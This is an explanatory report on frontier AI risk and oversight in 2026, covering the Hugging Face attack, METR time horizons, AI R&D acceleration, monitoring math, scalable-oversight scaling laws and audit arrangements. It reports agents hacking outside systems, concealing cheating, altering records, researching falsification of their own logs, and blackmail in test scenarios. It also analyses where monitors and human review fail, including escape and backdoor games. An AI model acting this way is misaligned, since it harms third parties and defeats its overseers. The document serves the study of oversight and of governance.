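The false belief that everything was simulated explains only part of the behaviour. When researchers at Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. These incidents were milder than OpenAI's in some ways. Each involved a single copy of a model that kept to its assigned exercise and did not hide what it had done, and in some cases the model tried to stop. OpenAI's agents had formed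 a large group and worked to conceal their cheating.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had warned of something similar before the Hugging Face attack. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. The Decoder reported that METR also documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

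"Plausibly" and "minimal" matter here because METR was judging what agents might be able to start, which is a much lower bar than surviving once people try to shut them down. The July attack confirmed part of that judgement, since hundreds of agents pursued a project of their own for days without OpenAI's knowledge. But they did so inside tests that OpenAI had started and could end.

Until 2026, some of the best-known evidence of misbehaviour came from invented scenarios. Anthropic found that frontier models took harmful actions in scenarios about blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Its later case studies include one agent that altered records and another that hid a code change. Researchers design such scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so the results don't measure how common it is in ordinary work. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic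 has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but a developer can improve a model's score on a familiar test without fixing the behaviour elsewhere.

The July incidents had real victims even though both companies were running tests, which weakens the usual reply that bad behaviour in a test harms nobody.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

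p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes.

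An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean anyone can safely leave the model unsupervised for a day. It may be a better guide to the risk of misuse, because an attacker who fails half the time can try again.

Results also vary a lot around the average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

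The horizon of the best models has been doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year. By spring 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, was the first model to reach that range.

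METR's update of November 20 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics.

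Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of eight hours could therefore be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours.

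A constant doubling time for time horizons doesn't mean that ability rises at a constant rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

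A more serious objection is that METR's measure may not reflect how AI performs in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of the measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than those Google observed. This criticism applies to the projections, which estimate task lengths from a different index, and not to METR's measurements. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its human testers know less about each project than regular staff would.

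Naam's comparison suggests that companies will hand long, messy projects to AI agents more slowly than the charts imply. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can often check whether an attack has worked.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from inside Anthropic. A METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the findings, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the main figures. The figures all compare recent progress with an earlier period. For the overall judgement, that period ran from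 March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

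METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0 and everything else for 0.2. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. These figures measure speed, not the share of the research that AI does, which could be much larger if people still do the slowest parts.

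Readers outside Anthropic can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

An earlier episode shows why the cuts matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version of that report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a different impression from the unpublished version.

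The difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches special importance to a doubling of pace caused by AI. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already reached that point, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

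Whether faster progress compounds depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is the unknown in Bostrom's formula. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But its staff rejected every evaluation that models designed for them, which suggests that research judgement could become a bottleneck. A year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to tell whether it will.

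### Hacking and biology

Dangerous ability is easiest to see in hacking. ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack, contains 898 tasks, some so hard that its creators suspected they were impossible. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had solved 700 of them (78%) at least once. The attack is stronger evidence than the score, because Hugging Face's servers were not a test designed to be solved.

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

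This trial is better evidence than a written exam, because someone can know the steps of an experiment and still be unable to carry them out. But a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean no effect. The volunteers were also beginners, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

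### How complete is the public record?

Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Anthropic found its four cases by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a company that searched less would find fewer and look safer. The victim was the first to announce what OpenAI's agents had done, so the public might have waited much longer to hear about it if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems.

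Companies also decide how much to reveal. Disclosing a serious incident can invite lawsuits and regulation, but a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises the model. Journalists favour the dramatic cases, and millions of uneventful runs go unreported. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Without such logs, nobody can calculate how often agents misbehave or whether the rate is rising.

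The gaps weaken some conclusions more than others. One well-documented attack proves that such attacks can happen, even if many others remain hidden. It is also fairly safe to say that loss of control has done little harm so far, because serious harm, such as a collapsed bank or a hospital without power, would be much harder for a company to hide than a leaked file.

A short record of small losses is weak evidence about rare disasters, though, such as the 1-in-2,000 yearly risk in the earlier example.

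### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei (2026) accepts that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater ability could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and Amodei expects the possible scale to keep growing after that.

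The forecast is about what such agents could do. For the damage to happen, several other things would also have to be true.

The agents would have to become vastly better at hacking, going from breaking into dozens of servers at one company to breaking into a large part of the world's computers, which run many different kinds of software. METR's evidence of faster progress makes a big improvement by 2027 plausible, especially because hacking gives clear feedback, but it doesn't show an improvement of that size.

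The agents would also have to stay about as badly behaved as they were in July. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If that training works, the next group will be more capable but less likely to misbehave. Amodei's argument assumes that capability will grow faster than developers can fix such behaviour, which is possible but unproven.

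The agents in July attacked one company to help them pass a test. Taking over the internet would require either a goal that the takeover served or an attack that spread much further than the agents needed.

Persistence may be the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could halt them once it knew about the break-in. A lasting botnet would require agents that had found other computers to run on, or malware that kept working after the agents had stopped. Defenders would also have to be slow to detect it. OpenAI took nine days to trace the break-in to its own agents, but a monitor that works as promised would reduce that to minutes.

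As an illustration, if each of these five conditions had an even chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 3% of the time. With damage of $300 billion, the expected loss would be about $9 billion, enough to justify a good deal of spending on monitoring and security. The true chance could be higher because the conditions are linked. More capable agents would also be better at avoiding monitors and finding other computers to run on.

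Amodei runs a company that competes with OpenAI, but the essay says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The six-to-12-month window opens in March 2027, so it is too early to test the forecast. It will look less likely if monitors catch the next group of agents within half an hour, but another nine-day delay, with a stronger model, would be a reason to take it much more seriously.

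## Can people oversee systems that outpace them?

People can oversee AI systems that work much faster than they do, but only if other AI systems do most of the monitoring. This works best when the monitor is nearly as capable as the system it watches and doesn't share its faults. Experiments suggest it works much less well as the capability gap between them grows. Outsiders can also check a company's oversight, but the company decides who gets access and what they may see.

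### Layers of oversight

A company can put several layers of oversight between an AI system and the harm it might do:

| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop | How greater capability strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approving actions | One proposed action at a time | That action, before it happens | There are too many actions, and they are harder to judge |
| Automated monitoring | Whatever activity the company connects to it | A whole run, within minutes, if the company lets it | The monitor may be weaker than the agent or share its faults |
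| Safety staff and the board | Alerts, test results and internal plans | Staff can often only advise; a board can halt a project | They have less time between one model and the next |
| Outside auditors | Documents and data that the company provides | Nothing directly, but they can publish what they find | The model may be out of date before the audit ends |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work inside the company, within agreed limits | Nothing directly, but they can raise an early warning | They need more time, skill and computing power |
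| Regulators | What the law entitles them to see | Whatever the law allows | Companies know far more about the models than they do |

Layers of oversight help most when they miss problems for different reasons. If each of three layers independently misses 10% of problems, only one problem in 1,000 gets past all three. In practice, though, the higher layers depend on information from the lower ones. OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so its safety staff had no early alert to act on or pass up to the board.

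### Why people can't check everything

In the simplest kind of oversight, an agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. This works for rare, important decisions, such as sending a large payment, but fails when agents act quickly.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Each hour of activity would take 3 million seconds to review, so the company would need about 833 reviewers on duty at once. It would have to employ 3,500 reviewers working 40 hours a week to cover nights and weekends as well.

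The company could instead review a random 1% of actions, which takes about eight reviewers. But if an agent carries out a harmful plan in five steps, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is small:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

To have a 95% chance of catching one rare plan through random checks, people would have to review about 45% of all actions, with about 375 reviewers on duty. Random checks are therefore poorly suited to catching such a plan, though they work well for estimating how often agents make common mistakes.

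These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful step they see. If they recognise only half, the 1% sample catches the plan about 2.5% of the time. According to *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, human review fails to scale partly because of its cost and partly because complex behaviour is hard to judge. One of its examples is an AI-written book summary, which a reviewer can't check properly without reading the book. Someone who approves 120 actions an hour, nearly all of them harmless, is also likely to start approving them without much thought.

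A system could also ask for human approval only when it matters most. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this as a game between a person and an agent. It proves that, under certain conditions, the person can keep oversight to a minimum without giving up guarantees of safety. A company would still have to find out whether its new model meets those conditions.

### Using AI to oversee AI

An AI monitor can read all 100,000 actions. If it flags 60% of harmful steps and 0.5% of harmless ones (both figures are invented), it raises about 500 false alarms an hour, which four people can check. If its mistakes on different steps are unrelated, it misses all five steps of the harmful plan only about 1% of the time (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01). The company would then catch about 99% of such plans instead of 4.9%, with half as many reviewers.

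Most of that improvement depends on the monitor's mistakes being unrelated. If it misses one step because it doesn't understand what the agent is doing, it will probably miss the other four for the same reason, and the chance of catching the plan falls back towards 60%. The four people also have to find a rare real case among 84,000 false alarms a week.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how weaker but trustworthy overseers can supervise a stronger system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposals. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the flaws in the other's case. In self-critique, a model points out problems in its own work. Other researchers have tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's judgements can outperform the weaker model.

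Some evidence supports checking the steps of a system's work as well as the result. *The Oversight Game* cites an experiment by Lightman and others in which feedback on each step of a model's reasoning improved its mathematics significantly more than feedback on the final answer alone. But steps in mathematics are clearly right or wrong, unlike those in much other work.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect overseers. Each one scores both the action an agent wants to take and a baseline, such as doing nothing. The method then adds up the differences:

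Δ = Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(baseline)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. If three overseers each give the baseline 0.5 and give the proposed action 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. A higher total means more caution is needed, so an action can stand out even if only one overseer notices anything odd. If no overseer notices anything, the total is close to zero, however harmful the action is.

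All these methods assume that judging work is easier than doing it, and that the overseers don't share the faults of the system they watch. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave reason to doubt both assumptions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the three investigators handled about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, but it missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

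They also concluded that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Most companies that use agents on a large scale will face the same choice between an AI overseer with known faults and very little oversight.

### What happens as the gap widens

The best-known attempt to measure this is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They then rated every model's skill in each role with the Elo system, which chess players use. Under that system, the overseer's chance of winning is:

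p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − V)/400))

V is the overseer's rating at the game and S is the rating of the system it oversees. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues also needed a measure of general ability. They took it from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Skill at a game should stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, rise with general ability, and then level off once the model plays perfectly. From the fitted curves, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability:

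| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the most successful of the four games, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other three. The estimated success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

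These estimates already allow for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a 66% chance of success overall. Extra steps helped most in games where greater ability benefited overseers more than their opponents. When the opponent had the advantage at equal ability, a single step seemed to work best.

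In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from greater ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more, because stronger models were more likely to write a malicious program that still worked, not because they hid their changes better. Companies may therefore be able to improve oversight by choosing tasks and rules that favour the overseer, as well as by building better overseers.

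The percentages are a poor estimate of the chance that a real company loses control, because the researchers told the models to misbehave and the games were far simpler than real work. A real company can also limit an agent's permissions or shut it down. The general pattern is more believable because other researchers have found it too. *The Oversight Game* cites work from 2024 in which weak models could judge stronger ones in some cases, but not once the gap between them became too large.

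Engels and colleagues also considered what happens if a company has to repeat the process with each new generation of models and any failure is permanent. The time until the chance of still having control falls to half is:

t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

In this formula, p is the chance of failure in each generation and τ is the time between generations. If p is 10%, the chance of keeping control falls to half after 6.6 generations. That is more than six years if a new generation arrives every year, but just over two years if one arrives every four months. Slower development would therefore help even if oversight did not improve, as long as the longer gaps did not lead to bigger jumps in capability between generations.

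### The White House Accord

Someone in the company has to decide which monitors to run and what to do about their alerts. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about who should be responsible for this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

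1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from getting into outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
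4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its measures could still become law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

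The accord has some value because six rivals agreed in writing on what good oversight should include, and journalists, investors and legislators can hold them to it. The board committee is a sensible addition because it lets safety staff bypass executives who have a product to launch. But no Chinese developer signed, three of the four layers are inside the company, and a signatory that ignored them would risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

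Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI saw a danger but lacked the authority to act on it. A board committee would help only if the warnings reached it and its members were willing to delay a profitable model.

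The federal government had little more power than the auditors. In early August, it agreed with the leading AI companies on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether a company is following it.

### How much outside auditors can see

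OpenAI says outside assessors protect a company against "self-confirmation", which is a good reason to use them. A team that has spent a year making a model safe may be too ready to believe it has succeeded.

Auditors' access has grown quickly. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran experiments to test whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous. METR (2025) published a review of those experiments in October 2025. The review was deliberately limited to the methods and results, and a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR made 17 recommendations.

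*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that began the following summer, on July 21, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood Research, studied how much of the agents' activity OpenAI was monitoring and how well the monitoring would stand up to an uncooperative agent. They had access to internal code and the monitors' settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new weaknesses and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. There is a good case for keeping such details private, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it also means that the public has to trust OpenAI to fix the weaknesses.

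### The METR and Redwood investigation

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies let independent researchers lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. It also listed the access they would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigation that OpenAI then agreed to provided only some of it:

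| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering just over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
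| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the internal model either. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems.

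No law required OpenAI to allow the investigation, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report except the broad terms of the engagement. It allowed the investigators to print no more than 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

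The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, defend the arrangement. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much fuller records, so they substantially expanded and revised their report. They consider early access by outsiders very valuable and think the exercise set an excellent precedent. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

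Critics object that OpenAI set highly restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. They compare it with plane crash investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to start and doesn't let the airline edit its report. Some want a law that would give investigators similar powers after a serious AI incident.

The critics are right that an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to get access again has a reason to be gentle, as the investigators themselves recognised. But the report was unflattering to OpenAI. Besides the attack, it described agents researching how to falsify their own records. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop them next time, because the investigators weren't allowed to assess that.

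### Embedded evaluators

An investigation after the event comes too late to prevent the harm. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this and called on governments to require it of other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

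Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is good for access, because someone who is there every week can learn how decisions are really made and notice when staff quietly drop a safety test. But bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators and can stop inviting them. Even legal powers don't guarantee action. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had spotted problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

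OpenAI announced its first programme on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone would be able to tell, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
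- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, an AI research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training runs.

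These evaluators have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. None of the four can read Slack, the staff messaging service.

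Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and the work they will do, but concludes that the programme doesn't keep Altman's promise. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord, which asked for less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and it is awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that might buy it. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

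OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution is reasonable because anyone with full access could leak trade secrets or details that would help someone steal a model. But companies already manage that risk with their own staff, so it is a better reason for background checks and confidentiality agreements than for keeping evaluators away from most employees.

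The publication terms are stronger than METR's were in 2025. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publicly explain how any cuts affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't answer. These terms protect readers from a falsely reassuring report, but they don't supply the missing evidence. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale had warned that the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

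### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Oversight also depends on people reporting problems. A single company might have dismissed its share of the 44 incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report as oddities. If every company reported such incidents, as pilots report near misses, investigators could look for patterns before anyone gets hurt.

Even specialists can be slow to report problems. On July 25, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, began a routine hacking evaluation. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of the test in some cases, and the institute told OpenAI on August 3, according to OpenAI. OpenAI now plans clearer rules for who must tell whom, and when.

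California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed in 2025, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Because these deadlines start at discovery, they don't address slow detection, which was OpenAI's main failure in July. They may also give a company a reason not to look closely for incidents, unless regulators or auditors check its monitoring.

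Employees often know about a problem long before it becomes an incident. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks when they report such a danger. An engineer on a product team may see the same danger and have weaker protection. Protection from dismissal also doesn't ensure that anyone will listen, as the reported warnings at OpenAI suggest.

Embedded evaluators could give worried employees someone independent to talk to, but OpenAI's terms make that difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and leaks, but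 they also prevent employees from raising complaints about it with Apollo in confidence.

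## At what point should stricter rules begin?

Audits, embedded evaluators and constant monitoring cost too much to require for every AI model, so lawmakers and companies need a way to decide which models stricter rules should cover. They have four main options: the compute that went into a model, the size of its developer, what the model can do, and how much risk it poses. Compute is the easiest to check, but it is becoming a worse guide to ability. Risk matters most, but nobody can measure it well. The most defensible approach is to use compute and spending to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to decide which safeguards those models need.

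| Trigger | What it measures | When the figure is available | Who measures it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training starts | The developer | Leave some stages of training out of the count, or train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Developer's size | Revenue or research spending | Usually once a year | Accountants | Put the model in a separate company |
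| Measured capability | Results on tests | During or after training | The developer, sometimes with outsiders | Test half-heartedly, or miss a model that is hiding its ability |
| Estimated risk | Likely harm, given the safeguards | After the tests and a review of the safeguards | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside reviewers | Choose favourable assumptions |

### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before starting to train it. For the main stage of training, a common rule of thumb is:

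C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute depends on how many weights a model has and how many text fragments it reads. A model with 200 billion weights that reads 10 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute gives regulators more warning than any other property of a model.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that in the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold.

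Compute thresholds become outdated quickly as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. If efficiency only tripled each year, that would take about two years. Small developers may gain less than the average, because some of the biggest past improvements saved the most compute in very large training runs.

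Some frontier models already fall below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied the threshold to each model separately would have missed them. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably estimate it themselves. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

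Regulators could lower the compute threshold every year to keep up. But if they cut 10^25 operations sixfold each year, the threshold would fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 after three years. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which many small developers can afford. Toh and Jain therefore recommend using a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, never as proof that a model below it is safe. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below 10^25 if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

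### The developer's size

A financial threshold doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, and regulators can check it against the audited accounts companies already keep. It also protects small developers. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that heavy compliance costs can entrench large companies because only they can afford to comply.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold based on both compute and the developer's size. Its rules, which include government power to block a dangerous release, would apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

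A startup with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt from these rules even if it trained one of the world's most capable models. Because the rules apply only to models that meet both the compute and the money conditions, even the largest companies can become exempt as training requires less compute. A model that needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would need less than 10^25 a year later, and would then be exempt regardless of its developer's size. Regulators could prevent this by applying the rules to any model that met either condition, but the rules would then cover many more harmless models.

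### Pretraining loss

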